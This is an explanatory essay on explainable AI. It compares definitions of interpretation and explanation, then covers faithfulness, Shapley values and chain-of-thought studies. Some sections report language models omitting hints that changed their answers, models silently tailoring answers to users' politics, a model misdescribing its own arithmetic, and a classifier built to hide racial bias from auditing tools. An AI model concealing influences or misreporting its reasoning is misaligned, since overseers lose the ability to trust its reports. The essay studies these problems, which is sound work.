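Erasmus and colleagues define interpreting the printout of the car's computation as turning it into an explanation that is easier to understand. They call the original explanation the *interpretandum* and the easier one the *interpretans*, modeled on the terms explanandum and explanans.

An interpretation is *partial* if the new explanation explains the same fact, and *total* if every part changes, including the fact to be explained. Explaining the emergency stop with the tree instead of the weights is a partial interpretation. As an example of a total one, suppose the printout explains why output 3 scored 0.91. An engineer who learns that output 3 stands for emergency braking can replace the label throughout, and the result explains why the car favoured emergency braking. With total interpretation, it isn't obvious why understanding one fact should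 help anyone understand another. Erasmus and colleagues answer that the two explanations must be related in a special way, and they discuss two candidates for that relationship.

An *approximative* interpretation replaces a difficult function f(x) with an easier function g(x) that gives similar outputs, for example one that keeps ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx small. An *isomorphic* interpretation keeps the structure and changes only the form, as a translator does with a sentence. This change can matter a great deal, since someone may understand a sentence in English but not its equivalent in another language.

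The short tree is approximative because it disagrees with the policy in 4% of scenes. Engineers could reduce the disagreement by adding questions, since decision trees can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. However, trees that match useful networks tend to become very large. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a close enough match counts as isomorphism rather than approximation. This uses "isomorphism" too loosely, because two models can give the same outputs and have nothing else in common.

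They also treat *local* and *global* as relative terms. One explanation is local relative to another if it explains a subset of the facts the other explains. If a network has learned to output |x|, the absolute value of its input, the simpler rule f(x) = x is a local explanation that covers only the positive inputs. An account of how the car responds to vehicles that cut in is local relative to an account of all its driving, and an account of this one stop is more local still.

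Ciatto and colleagues describe nearly the same operation and call it explanation. They write I_A(X) for how interpretable an object X is to an agent A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Explaining X means producing another object X′ such that I_A(X′) > I_A(X) for some agent A. If X is a model, the difference in performance between X and X′ on the inputs in question must also be below some small threshold δ. Nobody can measure I_A directly, because it depends on A's mind. But the definition requires only an ordering, and many people would rank a decision tree as more interpretable than a neural network. A then interprets the object by assigning it a subjective meaning, as drivers do with road signs.

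So an engineer who fits the tree is interpreting the policy according to Erasmus and colleagues, but explaining it according to Ciatto and colleagues. Palacio and colleagues are closer to the second view. They define explanation as describing facts in a way that helps people understand, and interpretation as assigning meaning to the explanation, for instance by agreeing that red on a heat map stands for high values.

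Ciatto and colleagues treat meaning as subjective and don't define it further, so they have no obvious way to call an interpretation wrong. Yet a passenger who takes the emergency stop as a sign that the brakes have failed has plainly misread it. Their definition of explaining also requires an improvement only for "some" agent, who could be the engineer who fitted the tree. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation only turns one explanation into another, so a passenger could follow the tree perfectly and still not know whether to take over the controls.

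### Gist, verbatim and the check-engine light

In his report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski starts from the decision the user has to make. He defines interpretation as relating a model's output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. Explanation describes the mechanism that led to the output, often so that someone can improve the system.

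His example is a car's "check engine" light. One explanation for why it came on is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. A driver could know either one without the other.

This distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store what they see or read in several forms at once. A *verbatim* representation keeps the detail, such as a 6% chance of rain, while a *gist* keeps the meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain". The simplest gists are categories, such as some or none, and slightly more precise ones are rankings, such as more or less. The theory holds that people form gists alongside the verbatim detail, not from it, and that when making decisions they prefer the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction.

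A good gist can require expertise. Broniatowski imagines a program that sorts online behaviour into two equally common classes, malicious and harmless, and is right 26.7% of the time. A novice might rank it below a second program that is right 52.4% of the time. An expert would notice that the second program is barely better than chance, while swapping the first program's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. The expert's gist, which depends on knowledge that isn't in the figures, is that the first program has some accuracy and the second has essentially none.

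A medical example shows the same contrast. A system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics because the chance of a bacterial infection is only 5–10%. The explanation lists the symptoms, the weight of each in the model, and the sum. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. An experienced doctor may still prescribe them as a precaution.

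If Broniatowski is right, adding detail to an explanation isn't enough to give anyone an interpretation, and no single measure of interpretability can suit everyone, because people differ in numerical skill, background knowledge and willingness to work through details. He also denies that simple models are interpretable in themselves. In one case, researchers built a model simple enough to plot one feature at a time, and it associated asthma with a lower risk of dying among patients with pneumonia. Medical experts could make sense of this because they knew that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. Someone without that knowledge might have concluded that asthma patients needed less care.

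Broniatowski cites only preliminary data for the distinction between interpretation and explanation in AI. Much of the research he reviews concerns how people handle numbers, risks and written stories. Psychological research also doesn't determine which word to use. In another of his examples, an algorithm recommends rejecting a would-be tenant, and the assessor concludes that the applicant is a risk because of a missing rental history. Broniatowski counts this as an interpretation, but it is also the kind of short, selective answer that Miller found people give when explaining things to each other. Broniatowski associates "how" questions with explanation and "why" questions with interpretation, so DARPA's "Why did you do that?" would be a request for an interpretation.

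### Interpretation before and after explanation

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also separates the words by what people do, but pays more attention to the order in which they do it. Zhong defines interpretation as *sense-reading*, or making sense of information one has received, and explanation as *sense-giving*, or conveying a meaning to someone else. An engineer might read the tree, conclude that short gaps lead to hard braking, and write a message about it for passengers. The engineer has interpreted the tree and then explained it, and a passenger who reads the message interprets it in turn and may not take it as the engineer meant it.

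Zhong classes fitting the tree as post hoc analysis, which supplies evidence for a person to interpret, rather than as interpretation or explanation. These distinctions are useful when something goes wrong, because the fitting, the engineer's reading of the tree, the wording of the message and the passenger's reading of the message can each fail separately. Zhong also gives separate definitions of interpretability for data, models and explanations, so a car could have an interpretable model and still give its passengers messages they can't follow.

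Zhong offers working definitions, not measurement scales, and doesn't test whether they lead to better explanations. The labels could also be clearer. Zhong uses names such as "InterpretModel" for the computational steps that extract evidence, and then has to add that running such a step is not interpretation as just defined.

### What the standards bodies chose

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, distinguishes explainability from interpretability much as Broniatowski does. Explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose.

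The international standards bodies ISO and IEC place interpretability under explainability, whereas NIST treats the two as parallel concepts. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term. Under its definition, a system is explainable if it allows a particular group of people to understand why it behaves as it does. A note adds that explainability methods can enable interpretations as well as produce explanations.

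A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft also defined the results of the two activities. An explanation is the result of expressing a reason for a decision in a way humans can understand, and an interpretation is the result of a human understanding such a reason. A passenger can reach an interpretation without an explanation by watching the other vehicle cut in.

The draft allows the reason to be either a *rationale*, meaning information on which the system based its decision, or a *justification*, meaning information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Suppose again that the car braked for a shadow just before the other vehicle cut in, and that the gap was then 20 metres. Under the draft's definitions, the short gap could still count as an explanation of the stop. Rudin's objection to second models would have little force against a definition this permissive,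 because it doesn't require an explanation to describe what the system did.

### The fitted tree under nine definitions

Some of these authors don't discuss a tree like the one fitted to the car's policy, so several of the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to it.

| Source | Verdict on the tree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Both | It presents the policy in understandable terms, and they don't separate the words. |
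| Rudin | Explanation | It is a second model that imitates a black box. |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Explanation, or an attempt at one | It approximates the policy for users and doesn't show how the network works inside. |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Both | It turns a difficult explanation into an easier one, which is still an explanation. |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Explanation | It is a more interpretable object that behaves much like the original. |
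| Palacio and colleagues | Explanation | It describes facts about the policy, and a person has yet to assign it a meaning. |
| Broniatowski | Neither, on its own | It gives a rule but not the mechanism, and doesn't connect the rule to the user's goals. |
| Zhong | Neither, until someone uses it | It is evidence that a person can interpret and then communicate. |
| ISO/IEC (March 2025 draft) | Explanation | It expresses possible reasons for the car's behaviour in a form that people can understand. |

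None of the nine definitions classifies the tree as only an interpretation, even though researchers often call decision trees "interpretable". The main reason is that this tree isn't the model that drives the car.

The tree counts as "both" for Erasmus and colleagues, but it fits their statistical model of explanation better than their deductive one. A deductive explanation requires true premises, and the premise "the car does what the tree indicates" is false in 4% of scenes.

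Broniatowski's definition is the most useful for the passenger because it identifies what the passenger still needs to be told: that the other vehicle came too close, that the danger has passed, and that the passenger doesn't need to do anything. We can test whether such a message works by asking passengers what they would do next, and whether it is correct by checking the road and the state of the car. That is a good reason to use "interpretation" to mean making sense of an output, model or behaviour for some person's purpose, though other authors may mean something else by it.

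### Krishnan's objection to defining interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition. As Erasmus and colleagues report her view, people who try to define interpretability, explainability or understandability tend to assume that every problem with opaque models should be solved by making the models more transparent, when there may be other solutions.

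Erasmus and colleagues find it plausible that other solutions exist, but reply that this is no reason to give up on defining "interpretable", especially when so many people confuse it with related terms. Their logic is sound. Even if a manufacturer can deal with some risks by testing the car, it doesn't follow that the word should stay vague for everyone who still uses it.

The nine verdicts still give Krishnan some support, because they show much about how the authors use two words and almost nothing new about the tree. People can decide whether the tree is good enough for a given job without calling it an interpretation, as long as they know how the engineers fitted it, what conditions it tests, how often its output differs from the policy's and who will read it. But an engineer who has to meet a requirement that contains the word "interpretable" needs to know what its drafters meant.

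### What the disagreement costs

Suppose a regulator requires a car's braking to be "interpretable" without defining the term. One manufacturer might add a screen that displays the tree, which would satisfy Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. Another might replace its network with a simpler model that obeys known constraints, to satisfy Rudin's. A third might keep the network and test whether passengers know what to do after a hard stop, which is closer to Broniatowski's. All three could claim to comply, but the regulator would be comparing a display, a model and a set of test results.

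Researchers have the same problem when they compare methods. Palacio and colleagues argue that groups working from different definitions solve different problems, so nobody can tell whose method is better. As a warning, they cite the neighbouring field of adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. Researchers there at first had no agreed definition of an attack and could each choose what the attacker was able to do. They proposed many defences that others quickly showed to be ineffective. Vague terms can also protect a field from criticism. Afroogh and colleagues complain that some defenders of explainable AI use the ambiguity to stay "strategically flexible" when critics test their claims.

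This vagueness can affect people's legal rights. Recital 71 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an automated system. Palacio and colleagues warn that this ambiguous wording could let companies bypass the requirement altogether.

American credit law is more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. A lender that reports a factor its model never used has broken this rule, whether one calls the report an explanation or an interpretation.

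## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes what the system did

A lender could tell a rejected applicant that their income was too low when its model never used income. This explanation would be *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing, and low income might even be a good reason to refuse a loan. But it would not be *faithful*, because it doesn't describe what produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which covers systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider it dangerous to conflate the two, and think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it.

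Suppose again that the car braked for a shadow just before the other vehicle cut in. The explanation "another vehicle cut in" is plausible but unfaithful, while "the car took a shadow for an obstacle" is faithful, though some passengers may find it hard to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system whose explanations come from a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote. This training makes the component's explanations resemble human ones but does not check them against the computation behind the decision.

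*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two common ways of measuring plausibility. Researchers compare the words a method highlights with the words people highlighted, or they ask people directly whether the explanation is plausible. Either measure can penalise a faithful method. If a model that screens job applications relies on the applicant's postcode, a faithful method will highlight the postcode and score badly because no human assessor highlighted it. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

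### Rationalisation after the fact

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point. Observing more decisions rules out some explanations, but only one matches the process the system went through. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation *introspective* if its information comes from that process, and a *post-hoc rationalisation* if it comes from somewhere else, such as a second program that has access only to inputs and outputs. Many methods fall between these extremes because they use some information from inside the network.

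The short decision tree that engineers fitted to the car's policy is a post-hoc rationalisation in this sense. It agreed with the policy in 96% of new scenes, but a fitted model can differ from the policy in any scene that nobody has checked. Sheh and Monteath would accept a rationalisation from a service robot that has puzzled its user, as long as it fits what the robot does, but not in an accident investigation. However, the person who receives an explanation may have no way to tell whether it is a rationalisation.

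A decision can have several faithful explanations, as long as they all fit the computation that produced it. A printout of the weights and an engineer's summary of what the layers compute could both be true of the same emergency stop. Sheh and Monteath qualify their talk of a single true explanation by adding that an introspective explanation is accurate to a particular level of abstraction.

The tree's 96% measures agreement in outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this *behavioural* faithfulness, and reserves *explanatory* faithfulness for explanations whose steps match the model's own. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of *x* by adding max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The formula √(x²) has perfect behavioural faithfulness because it always gives the right output, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness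 because the network never squares *x*.

### Shapley values and the meaning of "absent"

*Feature attribution* methods give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME takes these numbers from the simple model it fits to altered copies of the input. SHAP bases them on the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team members and the model's output as the winnings.

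Suppose a simplified model scores emergency braking from two features, the gap to the other vehicle (A) and the car's own speed (B). Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present, with v(none) = 0.1, v(A) = 0.5, v(B) = 0.3 and v(both) = 0.9. If the gap is added first, it raises the score by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it is added after the speed, it raises the score by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The speed adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

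With *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

The formula needs a score for the case where a feature is absent, but the car always has some speed and some gap, so somebody has to choose stand-in values. One engineer might use ordinary city traffic, with a 60-metre gap at 30 km/h. Another might use a slow queue, with a 30-metre gap at 10 km/h. The table shows what could happen when each explains the same stop, from a 20-metre gap at 50 km/h.

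| | "Absent" means city traffic | "Absent" means a slow queue |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature present | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score with the gap only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score with the speed only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the gap | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value of the speed | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The two columns rank the gap and the speed in opposite orders, although the model and the input are the same and neither engineer has made a mistake. The order differs because the columns answer different contrastive questions, one comparing the input with ordinary city traffic and the other with a queue. The short gap accounts for most of the difference from city traffic, where the car already moves at a moderate speed, and the speed accounts for most of the difference from a queue, where gaps are already short. A message that ranks the gap first therefore needs to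 name the comparison for the reader to know what the ranking means.

The values also don't show how the features interact. In the city-traffic column, a short gap alone raises the score by 0.4 and high speed alone by 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the gap is short *and* the car is fast. Shapley's formula splits this 0.2 evenly between the two features, and the result doesn't show the split.

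### Randomised models and fooled explainers

Attribution methods can also fail in more basic ways. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which shade the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network. They compared maps for a trained network with maps for the same network with randomised weights. A method that gives the same map for both cannot be showing anything that the network learned. Maps from plain gradients changed as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps had looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes the maps for the two networks as strikingly similar, which is right for guided backpropagation but not for plain gradients.

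Schuster and Boge collect other failures. In one experiment, shifting the input data by a constant changed several kinds of saliency map, even though the network's predictions stayed the same. Rudin showed the opposite problem with a picture of a husky, for which the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked very similar.

A developer can also deliberately build a model for which these methods give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real case. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that detected such inputs. Working with records of criminal defendants, it decided real cases by race alone but switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP then tended to rank the harmless feature as the most important, so an auditor who relied on them could have approved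 a discriminatory classifier. Even when the developer is honest, a model may behave differently on inputs that never occur in practice, and the explanation will reflect that behaviour too.

Different methods also disagree. Schuster and Boge cite work in which LIME and SHAP explanations rarely matched. Some of this may be harmless, since the two methods can address different questions, as the two engineers did. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues reported a more worrying result in 2024. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises it as showing that many popular methods do no better than random attribution, though methods designed for a specific task can be reliable.

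Oh still defends post hoc methods. Experts' accounts of their decisions are often reconstructed afterwards, and studies have found that what experts attend to can differ from the reasoning they report. We trust experts anyway because of their track record. Oh thinks an approximate explanation can likewise be justified if its users state its limits and test it.

This works well in science, the only setting for which Oh claims it. If an inaccurate account of a medical model suggests a new hypothesis about a disease, laboratory tests can confirm the hypothesis, and the account's inaccuracy no longer matters. It does matter in an accident investigation, because the model itself is being investigated. The comparison with experts is also a better reason to trust their judgement than to trust their explanations of it.

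### Schuster and Boge's criteria for robust explanation

There is usually no correct explanation to compare a method's output with, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem. They propose testing for consistency instead, in two stages.

*Explanation method robustness* concerns one method at a time. The method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Let z₁ and z₂ each be an input together with the model's output, and let X(z) be the explanation that the method gives for z. The requirements are then:

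- if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ
- if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Here d′ measures how far apart the cases are, d measures how far apart the explanations are, and people set the four thresholds to suit the application. The same requirements apply to whole models. A map that stays the same after randomisation violates the requirement for different explanations, and so does the map that fits both a husky and a flute. Because the same explanation may sometimes be right for two different cases, Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version, which requires only that different cases be unlikely to share an explanation.

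*Explanatory robustness* then compares methods that have each passed. Methods with the same goal should agree when they explain the same case, but not when they explain very different cases. Without the second condition, methods that highlight the edges in every picture would pass because they always agree.

These criteria are better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. Methods that share a flaw can agree consistently and be wrong, and Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. They present no new experiments and leave open how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correctness. The requirement that methods share a goal also needs care, because two engineers who both want to explain the same emergency stop may have different goals if they mean different things by "absent".

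Anyone with access to a model can test an explanation by changing a feature, or something inside the network, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Schuster and Boge therefore go too far when they call consistency, in general, the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy.

### Hints that change a language model's answer

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. Because the same network produces both, the chain of thought can look like the introspective explanation that Sheh and Monteath want. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports using a language model to classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. It classified 217 of them as relying on the reasoning as a true account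 of the model's computation. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 were classified this way.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that changing them can change the answer. The answer must depend on those steps and not on some unmentioned factor. The reasoning must be complete, including every critical cause. It must also be sound, following proper standards such as logic. Soundness doesn't belong with the other conditions because, as Barez and colleagues grant, a model can reason badly, and a faithful record of bad reasoning will be unsound.

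The usual experiment tests whether an explanation is complete. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Older models without training in extended reasoning did so less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

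In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that Young could score. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used made little difference.

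A second scoring procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave 82.6% overall. The two procedures' results differed much more for some hints.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
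| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Someone obtained this from the answer key without permission" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the gap for the professor hint probably comes from different definitions of acknowledgement. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 39% in Chen's study but 74.8% in Young's, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. A single percentage therefore cannot describe how faithful a model's reasoning is. Young also did not check either procedure against human labels.

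A person who reads only the final answer learns much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same data and found that in 55.4% of them the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer didn't. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. This gap matters more now that developers of the newest proprietary models tend to publish only a summary of the reasoning, because outsiders can't tell whether an omission comes from the reasoning or the summary.

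### Cues that arrive through tools

An AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, gets much of its information from emails, files and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether getting information this way affects what a model's reasoning mentions. The 15 models tested include some of the largest with public weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model has to infer them.

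The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's preference, and how often the reasoning then stated a decision to tailor the answer. If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of those include such a statement, the rate of unstated tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools on all 15 models. Raw material also produced fewer statements than summaries did on every model.

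Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to cues in user messages without saying so. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

These figures may overstate how much tailoring the reasoning leaves out. Each scenario comes with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue would still match it about half the time. The models matched it 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Some of the matching answers may therefore not have been influenced by the cue, so there was no tailoring for their reasoning to mention. If models ignore cues from tools more often, that could explain part of the gap.

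### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Putting a network's computation into a few sentences always leaves things out, and the hint may be one of them. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same chains. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting it changed 60% of the time. Another test alters the model's weights to remove a single reasoning step. By this measure, at least half of the chains they could test from one model contained a step that mattered.

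They also sampled the reasoning 16 times per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one sample mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples barely raised the chance that the reasoning mentioned the hint.

The 90% offers limited reassurance because a user normally sees only one sample. If every sample had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but the single sample a user sees would omit it 87% of the time.

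The other tests show that the written reasoning often affects the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava found that it can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. This is good evidence that chains of thought are more than decoration. But the hint made the difference between the two answers, so someone who asks why the model chose C and not B needs to know about it above all. Leaving it out is a serious flaw in an explanation, whatever the omission is called.

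Measurement alone cannot currently settle such disputes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold-standard measure of faithfulness when the model's true reasoning is unknown, so every current test is a proxy. The paper suggests that studying a model's parameters directly could help.

### Mechanistic interpretability as a claim about explanation

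Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, which looks at how the parts of a network work together, by the kind of explanation it seeks. Such an explanation must have four properties:

- *Model-level*: it explains the network itself and not the larger system around it. Reading an agent's chain of thought is a way of explaining the system.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. A passenger's rule of thumb about when the car brakes may predict well, but it doesn't meet this condition.
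- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. This rules out correlations, and also purposes, such as "the car braked to avoid a collision".
- *Falsifiable*: some result could show that it is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the reason for such a requirement: if a check can't refute an explanation, nearly anything will pass it.

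The definition rests on the claim that trained networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour, in the form of computations on learned representations. An account of a network is explanatorily faithful to the degree that the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the network's actual ones. Researchers can therefore check whether an account is right about the network's internal computations, which behavioural faithfulness does not let them do.

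By this measure, however, the full printout of the car's computation would be perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they describe into a form people can understand. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise well. If it is false, some networks will have faithful descriptions that nobody can follow. They also acknowledge that explaining a model may not explain a system that combines it with tools or other models, as autonomous systems often do.

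*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives an example of what the approach can add. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. An attribution method could highlight the label but not explain why the model relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. Kästner and Crook admit that such work takes far more time and labour than running LIME.

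### A circuit for the capital of Texas

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of such investigations into the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's internal activity using *features*, units that are easier to label than neurons because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, left out the minor ones and grouped the rest by hand. The resulting diagram shows a *circuit*, a hypothesis about the steps that led to the answer.

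One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker route led straight from Dallas to Austin. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". The hypothesis could easily have failed this test, because a model that had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin should still have answered "Austin".

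The study also compared a circuit with the model's explanation of its answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the model added 36 and 59 partly using features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The model produced this explanation after the answer, in reply to a separate question, so the case is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a component that learned to explain from human explanations than to a failure of chain of thought, which is how Barez and colleagues treat it.

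Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams contain "error nodes", which represent activity that the features don't reproduce. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so it can't explain why the model used those words and not others. The swap from Texas to California is strong evidence for one step in one answer, but the researchers would need further experiments to show that the model handles other questions the same way.

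## Explaining behaviour by goals and beliefs

If asked why a car braked, most passengers would probably say "to avoid a collision". This is a *teleological* explanation, one that explains behaviour by the purpose it serves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude teleological explanations from mechanistic interpretability because these don't trace the steps from input to output. But people routinely explain each other's behaviour by its purpose, and many researchers think autonomous systems should offer the same kind of explanation.

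### Two senses of "intentionality"

In everyday English, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a wider sense, which *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines as "aboutness". Unlike an iceberg, a belief is about something. That something doesn't have to exist, as when a child believes in Santa Claus.

Acting on purpose requires internal states that are about something, because a goal has to be a goal of achieving something. But being about something isn't enough for acting on purpose. A street map is about a city, yet it does nothing on purpose. Similarly, when the car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, one of its internal states is about an obstacle that isn't there, but it doesn't follow that the car then brakes on purpose.

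Many philosophers think that a machine's states are about things only in a *derived* way, because of how people use the machine. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a vending machine that enters a certain state whenever it accepts a US quarter. Its owner moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as the US quarter. The same state now indicates a quarter-balboa, and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Similarly, a car that brakes for a shadow makes a mistake only because engineers built it to detect obstacles rather than dark patches on the road. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising theories deny that human thoughts come to be about things in a fundamentally different way.

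### Three stances towards the braking car

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or *stances*, for predicting what a system will do. Its example is a chess computer, but the stances apply equally well to the car.

In the *physical stance*, one predicts a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. A mechanic who finds a leak in the brake line can predict that the car won't stop within 12 metres. In principle, one could predict every brake command by following the electrical signals through the car's chips, but nobody could do the calculation in practice.

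The *design stance* ignores what the parts are made of and assumes each does its job. If an engineer knows that the planner commands emergency braking whenever the gap is too short for gentle braking, they can predict the stop without knowing anything about the chips. The prediction fails if a part is broken. This stance is less helpful with a learned network, because training set the weights and nobody gave each one a job. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict in this way.

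Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the system as a rational agent. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) says we first work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do what best serves those desires if its beliefs are true. The car has a clear view of the other vehicle, so it ought to believe that the vehicle is 20 metres ahead. Its purpose is to carry passengers safely, so it ought to want to avoid a collision. Gentle braking would take 48 metres, so we predict that it will brake hard.

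Predicting a self-driving car's behaviour from its goals and beliefs requires no knowledge of its weights, but it assumes that the car is well designed. An observer who sees an empty road will not predict that the car will brake for a shadow. Afterwards, the observer can explain the braking by saying that the car falsely believed there was an obstacle, but this is much easier than predicting it.

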